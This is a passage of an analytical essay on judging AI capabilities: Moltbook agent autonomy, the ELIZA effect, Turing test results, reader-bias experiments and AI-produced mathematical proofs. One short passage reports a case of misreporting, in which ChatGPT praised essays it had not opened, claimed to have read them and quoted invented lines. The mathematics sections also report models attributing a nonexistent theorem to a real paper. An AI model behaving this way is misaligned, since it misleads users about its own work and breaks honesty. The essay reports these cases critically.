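Moltbook's instructions suggested that agents share something they had helped "your human" with, which probably explains why so many used the phrase. For the other themes, Li concludes that the viral stories were overwhelmingly driven by people.

### How far posting times can be trusted

That conclusion may be right, but the timing evidence for it is weak. No clearly regular agent started any of the six themes, but Li could classify the timing of only four of the first posters, and regular agents made up 15.3% of all classified agents. If the four had been picked at random, the chance that none was regular would be 0.847^4, or about 51%.

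The declines after the restart don't show that people were the cause either. Li attributes talk of "my human" to the platform, yet it fell more than most of the themes Li attributes to people. Jokes and news also lose their appeal within days, whoever started them.

The shutdown itself may have distorted the measure. If the calculation included the outage as one long interval, an agent that posted exactly every four hours, with ten such intervals before a 44-hour outage and ten after it, would have a CoV of about 1.4. Li's method would class this regular agent as influenced by people. Agents that posted both before and after the outage would then look irregular because they had come back, which would make the natural experiment partly circular. In three-day windows after the restart, Li found much higher shares of regular agents, 48% and then 39%. This is what one would expect if the outage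 had inflated the original scores, though agents also tend to look more regular over shorter periods.

Li's account of the shutdown is also inconsistent. It dates the start to January 31 in some places and February 1 in another, which would make the outage about 68 or 44 hours long. The comparison figure of 36.9% irregular agents doesn't match the 54.8% reported elsewhere, and the larger figure would weaken the contrast. Li writes in one passage that heartbeat-driven agents resumed before their owners did, although every agent needed its owner to reconnect it. A quick return is therefore better evidence of an attentive owner than of an owner who writes the posts.

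An automated agent can have irregular timing even without an outage. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, collected 1.3 million Moltbook posts over 40 days and found that the default heartbeat was 30 minutes, not the four hours or more that Li describes. If an agent posts with probability q at each heartbeat, independently each time, its CoV will be about √(1 − q). An agent that posts at one heartbeat in ten on average would have a CoV of about 0.95, far above Li's limit for autonomy, without any human intervention.

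Zerhoudi and colleagues also examined the 100 most active agents that were still running at the end of their study. Of these, 99 had irregular timing, yet about a quarter of the gaps between their actions lasted less than a second, which is too fast for a person. The busiest agent made 58,995 posts and comments, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. This shows that irregular timing alone is poor evidence that a person is directing an agent, though it isn't a direct test of Li's method, which left out comments. Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, presents three Moltbook agents that wrote about their own memory and identity, and argues that machine signatures in their records rule out a person directing them.

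But automatic posting doesn't show that the ideas came from the model. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes Moltbook agents as programmable personas, because their owners write the files that set their beliefs, personality and posting rules. An owner could write "you are the prophet of a lobster religion" once and never touch the agent again. The agent would then post about the religion on a regular schedule, and Li's method would count those posts as autonomous. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), reviewing earlier Moltbook research, reports that agents' behaviour depended mainly on the personality file and changed little in response to other agents. Some agents can edit that file themselves, which makes it even harder to tell what the owner wrote from what the agent wrote.

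Moltbook's operators also influenced the agents, which regularly downloaded a checklist from the platform and followed it. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies to identify six changes in the platform's instructions. Firm limits on posting changed behaviour at once. Advice such as upvoting good posts had little effect until it became a step in the checklist. After Moltbook redesigned the checklist in March, daily posts halved. The operators could therefore change the behaviour of thousands of agents with one edit, whether or not the agents' owners were involved.

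The viral posts are therefore very poor evidence that machines had spontaneously developed religion or consciousness, but it is still unclear whether people wrote most of them. To find out, researchers would need the agents' instruction files and logs of what their owners typed. They could then rerun the same agents with neutral personalities and see which themes reappeared.

Asking the owners is a more practical way to start. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, followed 30,076 Moltbook agents that posted on a fairly steady schedule, and found that most became more repetitive over the weeks and slightly more like one another. A minority kept writing varied and distinctive posts. The researchers interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53 owners of distinctive agents. Owners of the more varied agents cared more about novelty, supplied a wider range of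 material and changed it when the posts became repetitive. They did not stand out from other owners by intervening more often.

Because the researchers chose agents for their novelty and did not assign owners to different practices, they can't show that the owners' efforts caused the variety. An owner may put more work into an agent that writes interesting posts. An experiment could settle this by giving identical agents to different owners, or by freezing the instructions of half the distinctive agents to see whether their posts became repetitive.

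## What readers add when they interpret the output

Readers can find more in a text than the program put there, even when nobody has steered the model or picked out its best work. This is called the ELIZA effect, after a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *ELIZA* (1966), Weizenbaum explained how the chatbot worked so that readers would stop being impressed by it.

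ELIZA searches each typed sentence for keywords. If it finds one, it splits the sentence according to a pattern and puts some of the pieces into a stock phrase. For example, it turns "It seems that you hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you". The same rule would turn "It seems that you fax me" into "What makes you think I fax you", because it copies whatever stands between "you" and "me" regardless of meaning.

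If ELIZA finds no keyword in the user's input, it prints a generic remark or reuses something it stored earlier. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user mentions early on that her boyfriend "made me come here". Much later she types only "Bullies", and ELIZA prints a question about whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come. The program found no keyword in "Bullies" and reused her earlier sentence, but a reader may see a perceptive link between the boyfriend and the bullies.

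Weizenbaum made ELIZA imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum called the knowledge and insight that a speaker credits to the listener in this way "the speaker's contribution to the conversation".

*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) discusses a 2025 exchange in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT which of her essays to send to a literary agent. It called one of them "a stunning piece" with "unflinching emotional clarity", although it had not opened the link she sent. When she asked whether it was really reading the essays, it said it was, and quoted lines she had never written. The praise would have suited almost any personal essay, so any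 insight it seemed to show had to come from a reader who already knew the essay. Putting the same praise under an unrelated essay would show how little the praise depended on hers.

The fact that today's chatbots do far more than ELIZA doesn't settle how much readers add to their output. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes an argument by the philosophers Cappelen and Dever that the impression of talking to someone soon fades with ELIZA but lasts with a language model. Freire and colleagues reply that better performance may simply strengthen the ELIZA effect. They also accept that these systems may really have some of the mental abilities people attribute to them.

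Readers may add most when a text describes feelings. In *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, Khadangi (2026) imagines a model writing that it feels a diffuse unease at the thought of being erased. Readers understand the sentence because they have felt unease themselves, and they can easily take this understanding as evidence that the model feels it too. But a model trained on many human descriptions of fear could write that sentence whether or not it felt anything.

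### Whether a model mirrors its interviewer

Three interviews with language models led to very different conclusions about the models' intelligence. In *Large Language Models and the Reverse Turing Test* (2022), the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski suggested that a model may act as a mirror, reflecting the intelligence of the person interviewing it. If so, an interview reveals more about the interviewer than about the model.

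The Salk Institute's *AI chatbot ChatGPT mirrors its users to appear intelligent* (2023) describes an example in which GPT-3, asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, answered 18 hours and 33 minutes. When the user first told it to reply "nonsense" to nonsensical questions, it did. The user's instruction therefore changed the output itself. Users add their own interpretation afterwards if they credit the model alone for a sensible reply or blame it alone for a nonsensical one.

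In the strong version of the hypothesis, the apparent intelligence comes from the interviewer. To test this, researchers could ask experts and beginners to put the same set of problems with known answers to several models, then rerun each person's prompts on every model. If the strong version is right, the number of correct answers will depend on who wrote the prompts and hardly at all on the model. The strong version would be wrong if beginners, using prompts that contained no hints, regularly got correct solutions to problems they couldn't solve themselves.

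Existing evidence counts against the view that a model's apparent ability comes only from the user. ChatBench users sometimes got questions wrong that GPT-4o reliably answered correctly on its own, and Jahani and colleagues got better images by running old prompts on a newer model.

The weaker claim that models match the level of their users has more support. Anthropic (2026) used Claude to estimate how many years of education someone would need to understand the prompts and replies in a million conversations. The average estimates for prompts and replies correlated at 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across the US states.

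These figures are less impressive than they look. A technical question usually needs a technical answer, whoever asks it. Averaging can also turn a weak correlation into a strong one. Suppose the average levels of prompts and replies change by the same amount from one country to another, while within each country the two levels are unrelated and their variance is ten times the variance between countries. The correlation would be about 0.09 between individual prompts and their replies, but about 0.99 between country averages of 1,000 conversations each.

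A sophisticated reply may also be wrong. Countries whose users wrote more sophisticated prompts had lower success rates, perhaps because those users tried harder tasks. Anthropic (2026) later reported that experienced users were more likely to get successful replies. These users may have learned to prompt better, or people who got poor results may have stopped using the model. A better test would ask the same questions in both simple and scholarly wording and check only whether the answers were right.

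### Calling a model a companion

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested whether presenting the same language models differently changes what people believe about them. In November 2024, they randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to four groups. Three groups each watched a different video, up to five minutes long, which presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The fourth group watched no video. The three videos had the same introduction, narrator and explanation of how models learn from data.

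Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much language models had each of 40 mental capacities. The companion video raised the ratings for thinking and feeling, but not for bodily states such as tiredness.

| Type of capacity | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| All 40 | 2.76 | 2.40 |

These effects are modest, and even the companion group put emotional capacities near the bottom of the scale. Some participants may just have repeated what the video suggested, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the effect persisted when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities the companion video had mentioned. Watching any of the videos also raised people's confidence in their ratings, from 4.47 to 4.95.

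The effect appeared again in August 2025, with 604 new participants and ten of the capacities. Participants also answered eight factual questions using prewritten replies from a fictitious chatbot called Theta. Half of the replies were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. Among those who had seen the companion video, people who had already used Theta gave lower cognitive ratings than those who had not (5.41 compared with 5.83). The difference was similar among those who had seen the tool video. Seeing a chatbot make mistakes may therefore weaken the effect of the framing, but this analysis was exploratory, and the difference in the companion group was only just statistically significant.

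The videos had little effect on whether people accepted Theta's answers. All four groups agreed with it between 74% and 77% of the time. The machine video did make people somewhat more wary of self-contradictory replies. They accepted 57% of these, compared with 62% for all participants. So people can change their opinion of a model's mind without relying on its answers much more or less.

### Being taken for a person

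In the standard version of the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a program at the same time, then decides which is the person. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran 1,023 such games of up to five minutes each, with undergraduates and people recruited online. Some models received only brief instructions to convince the judge that they were human. Others were also told to act like an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. The table shows how often judges took each program for the human.

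| Program | Undergraduates | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% |

ELIZA's overall rate of 23% gives some idea of how much the judges' own errors contributed. If judges guessed at random in some games against ELIZA and were right in all the others, they guessed in about 46% of them. Guessing can't explain GPT-4.5's 73%, because random guesses would give 50%. A general willingness to see a person in any text can't explain the gap between GPT-4.5 and ELIZA, because judges saw both programs in the same experiment.

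*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) added 15-minute games. With the same persona, GPT-5 won 59% of these and Llama 56%, while ELIZA won 17%. The results are strong evidence that a suitably instructed model can imitate a person in a short conversation well enough that ordinary judges can't tell the difference.

Passing the Turing test is weak evidence of intelligence. Instructions to act shy and use slang raised GPT-4.5's success rate from 36% to 73%, but they can't have made the model twice as intelligent. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs some instructions, and that a model without any might fail just by admitting that it is an AI. This is a good defence of the claim that the models passed, but it doesn't show that the test measures reasoning.

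Only 12% of the Turing test games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. Judges more often made small talk and paid attention to style. Some chose ELIZA because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude or sarcastic. So the test measures how well a program fits the judge's idea of a person, or avoids the judge's idea of an AI. This also explains how GPT-4.5, which was told to play a character that judges would find convincing, could beat real people, who were not.

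### Separating the text from the label

Researchers can separate the effect of a text's qualities from the effect of readers' beliefs about its author by varying the two independently. They take one story by a model and one by a person, and randomly tell each reader that the author was a person or a model. The invented ratings below, on a scale from 1 to 7, show why it helps to vary the author label separately from the story.

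| | Readers believe a person wrote it | Readers believe a model wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Story by a person | 5.6 | 4.8 |
| Story by a model | 5.0 | 4.2 |

If the comparison used only truthful labels, the person's story would score 1.4 points higher (5.6 − 4.2). Only 0.6 points of this come from the story itself, since that is the gap when both stories have the same label. The other 0.8 comes from the label. With real data, the label might affect one story's score more than the other's, and the gap would then not split so simply into these two parts. The same design works for art and moral advice.

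Another group should rate the stories with no label. These readers may still recognise a model's style, so the researchers should ask them to guess the author after rating the stories. If most guess correctly, they were not really blind to the source.

Agreement between readers shows how much a single reader's impression is worth. If V is the variance between the texts' true average ratings and W is the variance between readers of the same text, the reliability of an average over n readers is

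V / (V + W/n).

With V = 0.5 and W = 2, one reader's rating has a reliability of 0.2, while the average of 20 readers' ratings reaches 0.83. One person's report of an astonishing conversation is like a single rating, so it is weak evidence. But readers can also agree because they share a bias, such as mistaking fluency for good reasoning. Researchers can check for this by including fluent texts with planted errors. If readers rate the reasoning in those texts as highly as in fluent texts without the errors, they are probably judging the prose.

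Finally, researchers should fix their predictions, scoring rules and sample size before collecting data, as Chen and colleagues did for both of their studies. They expected the videos to affect how often people accepted Theta's answers, and had to report that they found no overall difference. Without a recorded prediction, they could easily have emphasised the one effect that did appear, for self-contradictory replies, and said little about the rest.

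### Denying an ability because a machine has it

Readers can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss an ability because it has been explained. Weizenbaum observed that once someone explains a program in plain language, its magic "crumbles away". Observers think they could have written it themselves and stop calling it intelligent. That was the right conclusion about ELIZA, because the explanation showed that the program could do very little. But explaining an ability doesn't always show that it is a trick. Lindsey and colleagues found some of the steps Claude takes to name Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, and those steps are evidence that it uses the intermediate fact that Dallas is in Texas.

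Knowing that a machine wrote something can therefore make readers too harsh or too generous. The label experiment detects both errors because it shows whether readers rate identical text lower or higher when they think a model wrote it. Sceptics can also ask themselves what output would change their minds. If they would dismiss a correct solution as imitation and treat a wrong one as proof of incompetence, we can't learn anything about the model from their verdict.

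### Meaning without understanding

Some philosophers think readers supply even the ordinary meaning of a chatbot's words. On an influential view associated with Paul Grice, meaningful language requires a speaker who intends to communicate something. If a chatbot has no such intentions, its output "Madrid is the capital of Spain" only resembles an English sentence, and is neither true nor false. Cappelen and Dever avoid this conclusion by arguing for a new theory of language in which human speakers are less central.

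Stone and Stojnić think the existing facts about human language are enough to explain how a chatbot's words can have meaning. In their view, words get their meanings from social conventions, and people also produce speech partly through mechanical processes. These processes can make people say something they didn't intend, as in a slip of the tongue, but the words keep their usual meaning. The sentence about Madrid can therefore be true even if the chatbot has no mind, intention or understanding of Spain.

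They add that common criticisms of chatbots assume the output means something. For example, ChatGPT's statement that it had read every word of Guinzburg's essays could be false only if it had a meaning. The example also shows that some mistaken beliefs about a model's abilities come from the output itself, since Guinzburg would have been misled just by taking the sentence literally.

This argument shows only that meaningful output is no evidence of understanding, not that models lack it. Someone who reads the sentence about Madrid as a claim about Spain is just reading English, but a reader who concludes that the chatbot knows about Spain adds an inference that needs its own evidence. Opponents who deny that the output has meaning can still accept that a person who relies on it will end up with a true belief.

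### Outputs that need no charitable reader

Some outputs succeed or fail regardless of how readers interpret them. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules, and its result doesn't depend on whether a person or a model wrote the proof. Tests can similarly check whether a computer program produces the right results. Interpretation made no difference to whether talkie's cipher decoder worked, but GPT-1900's vague remarks about physics counted as successes only if read generously.

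People still have to decide what to check. A proof assistant can confirm a proof of the wrong statement if someone has translated the theorem badly into formal language. A program that prints 13 for every input will pass a test whose only case is 6 + 7. A successful check rules out the possibility that the output only seemed right to a generous reader, but the model may still have reproduced the proof from its training data, or a user may have supplied the main idea.

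## Reasoning in research mathematics

When a model produces a correct proof, mathematicians can investigate where the argument came from more thoroughly than researchers in most fields could. They can search the literature for an earlier proof, record everything people typed to the model, and pose questions with no published answer. School-level benchmarks lack this last safeguard because their questions often appear in training data.

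Most well-known AI results in mathematics did not come from controlled tests. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) points out that people announce successes but not failures. They often leave out the number of attempts, the computing cost, the amount of human help and how much of the solution was already in print. He names one project, First Proof, as an independent assessment under controlled conditions, although he helped lead a team that entered it.

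### Questions with unpublished answers

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posed ten questions from their own research. They had already proved the answers, each in about five pages or less, but had never posted them online or presented them in a talk. In February 2026 they published the questions along with encrypted answers, which they unlocked about a week later. Until then, anyone could try the questions on any AI system, with full access to the internet.

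While choosing the questions, the mathematicians tried about 20 candidates on commercial models, partly to find out whether an answer already existed. These trials also created a small risk, because although the mathematicians had opted out of letting the companies train on their chats, they read the terms as allowing Google to keep the chats for three days and OpenAI for 30.

Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports that experts judged about five of an internal OpenAI model's ten solutions to be correct. A majority of assessors accepted six solutions from Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent. But the organisers set no grading scheme and did not check how much help participants gave their systems, so these results are weak evidence of what a model can do alone.

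For the second batch, the organisers ran every system themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Mathematicians contributed ten new problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages, and agreed not to discuss them with any AI system that would retain the conversation. The organisers dropped two other candidates after trials with AI models. The model immediately reduced one problem to a published result, and for the other it found a paper from which the answer followed quickly.

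Four systems took part between May 28 and June 1, 2026. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single general prompt, and the other three were harnesses that university teams had built to call public models many times. Each system had 24 hours to solve the problems without further human input, and could fetch published papers during the run. The organisers then published every solution, including the failed ones.

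Thirty experts refereed the 39 solutions (an OpenAI server error left one system without an answer to one problem). Two or three referees judged each solution without knowing which system had written it. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. One with a mathematical error could pass only if the referee was confident that a specialist could correct the error without the correction being checked.

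| System | Main model | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. Technical faults disrupted the Momus run, so its low score may be a poor measure of the underlying model.

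This design rules out several explanations for the successes. The systems could not have recalled finished solutions, because none were public. Nobody could steer a system towards the answer during the run, or hide its failures afterwards. The experts are also unlikely to have read the solutions too generously, because they checked the arguments in detail, although they knew that every solution came from a machine.

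People may still have contributed through the harnesses. ProofCouncil received passing grades on two problems that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro failed by itself, but its total cost was about 27 times as high. Its software may have made good use of the extra computation, but each system was run only once, so luck may account for part of the difference.

### Adapting a proof and finding one

The design also doesn't show how much a system borrowed from proofs of similar results. Richard Schwartz, who contributed one of the problems, had published a proof in 2025 that a paper Möbius band must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. For First Proof he restated the question in terms of maps that stretch and squeeze triangles, so that nobody could simply cite his theorem. Three systems passed, all by translating his published proof into the new setting. Two of them kept his labels B, T, D and H without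 citing the paper.

Schwartz had expected that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the new problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might work on it for years. The three solutions are therefore good evidence that models can adapt a difficult argument, but not that they could have found its central idea.

ProofCouncil's solution to another problem is better evidence of the ability to find a proof. The question was whether a curve that fluctuates randomly according to a certain equation can settle into more than one long-run pattern of behaviour. The three mathematicians who contributed the problem had needed four to five weeks to prove that the curve can't. ProofCouncil reached the same conclusion by a different route and proved a stronger intermediate result. It used published tools, including a lemma that the contributors had also needed but had used differently.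 All three referees rated the solution essentially flawless.

Some of the failures look more like a rehearsed style. On a problem from Larry Guth about maps between four-dimensional boxes, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro deduced the answer from a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove. It attributed this theorem to one of Guth's earlier papers, but the paper contains no such theorem. Referees often found that solutions covered routine steps in great detail and passed over the hardest ones, sometimes with a remark that a claim followed from "standard arguments".

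### Sorting out credit for the Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems that Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester now lists on a website. A problem listed as open may already have a solution that Bloom hasn't heard about. Scientific American reports that ChatGPT found a forgotten solution to one of these problems for the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney. He and fellow mathematician Mark Sellke then used it to find forgotten solutions to nine more and partial solutions to another 11.

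Tao started a public register of such contributions, which separates five kinds:

- standalone solutions, where nobody has found an earlier one
- solutions that an AI system produced although the literature already contained one
- solutions that build on published partial results
- collaborations between people and AI systems
- literature searches that turned up an existing solution

According to Scientific American, AI tools had helped reclassify about 100 problems as solved within months of October 2025, mostly through literature search. Finding a lost proof is useful, but it requires the model to recognise a solution, not construct one.

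An entry can also change category when someone finds an older paper. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems. Liu notes that one of these problems, number 397, had already appeared in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The model may have remembered a solution or worked one out, and a correct proof doesn't show which.

The proof for Problem 728 has a better claim to be a standalone solution. The problem is to find how large the gap a + b − n can be when a, b and n are whole numbers and a!b! divides n!(a + b − n)!, where n! means 1 × 2 × … × n. Sothanaphan (2026) explains the proof and its history in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*. On January 4, 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a proof that GPT-5.2 Pro had devised and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, had written in the language of the proof assistant Lean. The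 problem was vaguely worded, though, and other users of the website decided that this proof settled only one version of it. Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the version they thought Erdős had meant, and by January 6 he had a checked proof of that version too.

The proof chooses n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so that the gap is k. The problem then becomes whether one binomial coefficient divides another:

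C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m).

This holds if no prime p divides the left side more times than the right. By Kummer's theorem, the number of times p divides C(2m, m) is the number of carries when adding m to itself in base p. For example, 3 is 11 in binary, and 11 + 11 involves two carries, so 2 divides C(6, 3) = 20 exactly twice. The proof therefore needs an m that produces many carries for every small prime, and for which none of the numbers from m + 1 to m + k is divisible by an unusually high power of such a prime. A counting argument shows that most large numbers meet both conditions, even when k grows in proportion to the logarithm of n.

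Barreto confirmed that he had supplied no mathematical ideas, and Tao vouched that the model had produced the proof autonomously. A literature search found no earlier solution, but it found that Carl Pomerance had used the same link between carries and divisibility to prove related results in 2015. When users of the website told him about the new proof, he replied that modifying his own argument should give a similar result, and he soon wrote one up with slightly sharper bounds. So the model had no finished solution to copy, but it had a published method that needed only moderate changes.

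Within a week, AI systems had also solved problems 729 and 401, which turned out to be problems that could be solved by modifying the same argument. The three solutions are therefore much weaker evidence of general ability than three unrelated solutions would be.

### Open problems with a fixed budget

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) designed *FrontierMath Erdős* to avoid the weaknesses that Tao describes. Before the evaluation began, Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the open problems on his website, looking for ones whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. People had already tried AI systems on many of the site's problems, so any that those systems had solved were no longer open. A model had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300 and up to 72 hours of working time. It had no internet access, only an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics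 papers from 2022 or earlier.

Adamczewski and Bloom describe contamination as a spectrum. At one end, the literature contains the solution and the model reproduces it. Towards the other, the model combines known results and techniques in a way that would count as research if a person did it. Testing models on open problems excludes only the first kind, because even a famous problem might be solvable with a small change to an existing method that everybody had missed.

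A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. The GPT-6 Astra run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution.

With further attempts and larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra solved three more. One was the oldest open Erdős problem, which dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of such a set with n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. GPT-6 Astra proved that no such fraction exists.

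The model also proved the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, about graphs, which are sets of points with some pairs joined by edges. A tree is a connected graph with no closed loops. The conjecture says that a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges must contain every possible tree on k points, provided n is at least k. The proof counts the ways to list all the points in order and then pick out one that is joined to the first. If the graph has m edges, there are exactly 2m(n − 1)! ways. If some tree on k points is missing from the graph, an argument by induction shows that there are at most (k − 2)n! ways. It follows that

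2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!, and so m ≤ (k − 2)n/2.

A graph with more edges than this must therefore contain the tree. Bloom calls the proof "surprisingly short and elegant". It uses only counting and induction, which every mathematician knows, but nobody had combined them this way in more than 60 years.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems on every attempt, with six attempts at one and four at the other. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think the solutions to each problem include three distinct arguments. If the model had been reciting a proof, one would expect the same argument each time.

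The other 63 conjectures remained open, and 172 attempts at 56 of them all failed. The model may have found an argument that was too laborious to write in Lean within the budget, so a failure does not necessarily mean that it lacked a mathematical idea.

### Conjectures chosen at random

Bloom picked problems for their difficulty and interest, so the results do not show how models would do on an ordinary conjecture. To address this, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) drew 200 papers at random for *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* from recent mathematics preprints containing open conjectures, and then drew one conjecture from each. They fixed the sample in advance and reported every outcome, so the successes could not be selected afterwards.

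They gave the conjectures to three OpenAI models in turn. Each later model received only the conjectures still unresolved and the earlier attempts.

| Model | Conjectures tried | Proposed proofs | Proposed counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 33 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 11 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 11 | 6 |

The models proposed 55 proofs and 70 counterexamples, covering 62% of the sample. About 84% of these passed a review by a new copy of the model that had written them. No experts checked the solutions, and the new copy may miss the same mistakes as the original, so the true success rate could be noticeably lower.

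Many of the counterexamples also failed to test the conjecture's main idea. One was a graph with a single point, and another was the trivial group, which has only one element. The mathematicians who posed those conjectures had probably meant to exclude such cases but hadn't said so. In reviews by the same models, about 60% of the counterexamples from the first two rounds were ones a specialist would routinely try, and the rest were standard constructions. Five of the six from GPT-6 Astra Pro needed a less obvious change to known ingredients.

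Some of the proofs followed almost immediately from published results. Nine of the proofs settled conjectures that a later preprint had also settled. The first model could search the web, so it may have found the answers there, but three of the nine contained an independent argument.

The difference between 62% here and 3% on FrontierMath Erdős is probably due more to the problems than to the models. Mathematicians may have hardly tried to prove a conjecture they have just published, whereas most of Bloom's problems had resisted experts for decades. The standard of proof was also much lower for the 62% result. An announcement that a model has "solved an open problem" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how people chose the problem and how many others the model failed to solve.

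### Proofs that did not exist before

By the end of 2026, AI systems had settled several of the best-known problems in mathematics. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Liu reports that Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code with a short explanatory note.

In May, an internal OpenAI model had already disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane grows only barely faster than n, as n^(1 + e) with e shrinking to zero as n grows. The model's disproof uses a construction from algebraic number theory. Liu reports that nine mathematicians verified and explained the argument, and that many mathematicians think its new method makes the result worthy of a top journal.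 Days later, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof.

Recall can't explain such a result. A model can reproduce a proof only if the proof, or something very close to it, was in its training data or context, and nobody had written this one. Numerous papers had addressed the conjecture, as Adamczewski and Bloom note, but they had produced only partial results. Coaching towards a known answer can't explain it either, because whoever poses an open problem doesn't know the answer, like the people who asked the horse Clever Hans questions they couldn't answer themselves. An expert can still suggest a promising approach, though.

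How often models produce such results is harder to establish. According to Liu, in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, grouped into 372 families of results, from about 4,000 attempted problems. This release is more informative than most announcements because it gives a rough number of attempts. But the number of manuscripts is not a count of proved theorems, because about half were unverified when they appeared, and within days OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised 14.

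Models can prove conjectures as well as find counterexamples. GPT-6 Astra proved three of the five Erdős conjectures it resolved and disproved the other two. In the random sample from Jenne and colleagues, counterexamples made up 56% of the proposed solutions, but that may be due more to loose wording in new conjectures than to models being especially good at refutation.

The argument against recall may not hold if a model had access to unpublished work. In August 2026, OpenAI released AI solutions to ten open problems, all with Lean proofs. Liu writes that researchers in the field raised the possibility that key ideas had come from their own unpublished work. The Lean proofs can't show where the ideas came from.

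Judging how much a new proof recombines known techniques is also hard. Experts could compare the solution to problem 728 with Pomerance's work because the argument was short and there were few relevant papers. Comparing the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof with earlier work will take far longer, although mathematicians can already rely on the theorem. Bloom says it will also take time to work out how the hardest of the five Erdős solutions relates to existing research.

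### Recording who did what

In nearly all these cases, people chose the problem, which is a large part of research. Abouzaid and colleagues took most of the questions in the first batch from lemmas, the intermediate steps of larger proofs, and say that identifying such steps takes significant effort. Mathematicians had done that work before a system tried to prove the lemmas. Erdős likewise posed the unit-distance problem decades before a model solved it.

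In *From Solvers to Research*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) recommend that anyone claiming a research result report the human contribution separately from the proof's correctness and originality. Some papers now do this. In *Extremal Chowla Sets and Their Linear Analogues*, Aliabadi, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) studied how large a set can be if every element's order is greater than the size of the set. An element's order is the number of times it has to be combined with itself to get back to the starting point. They worked with Google's Co-Scientist system and describe who did what. The table compares their account with three other cases.

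| Work | Who chose the question | Who supplied the argument | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problem 728 | Barreto, with other users settling what it meant | GPT-5.2 Pro | Lean |
| First Proof, second batch | The contributing mathematicians | The AI systems | Expert referees |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Bloom | GPT-6 Astra | Lean |
| Chowla sets | The human researchers, who also planned the sequence of questions | Co-Scientist suggested strategies and drafts; the researchers repaired gaps and added missing assumptions | The researchers |

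The theorems in the Chowla paper are correct, and Co-Scientist helped find them, but the paper is weak evidence of what the system could have done alone. The researchers may have supplied the decisive step whenever they chose the next question or added a missing assumption. A summary of who did what can't show how often this happened. With a complete transcript, others could rerun the same system without the researchers' corrections and see which theorems it could still prove.

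## Creativity and novelty

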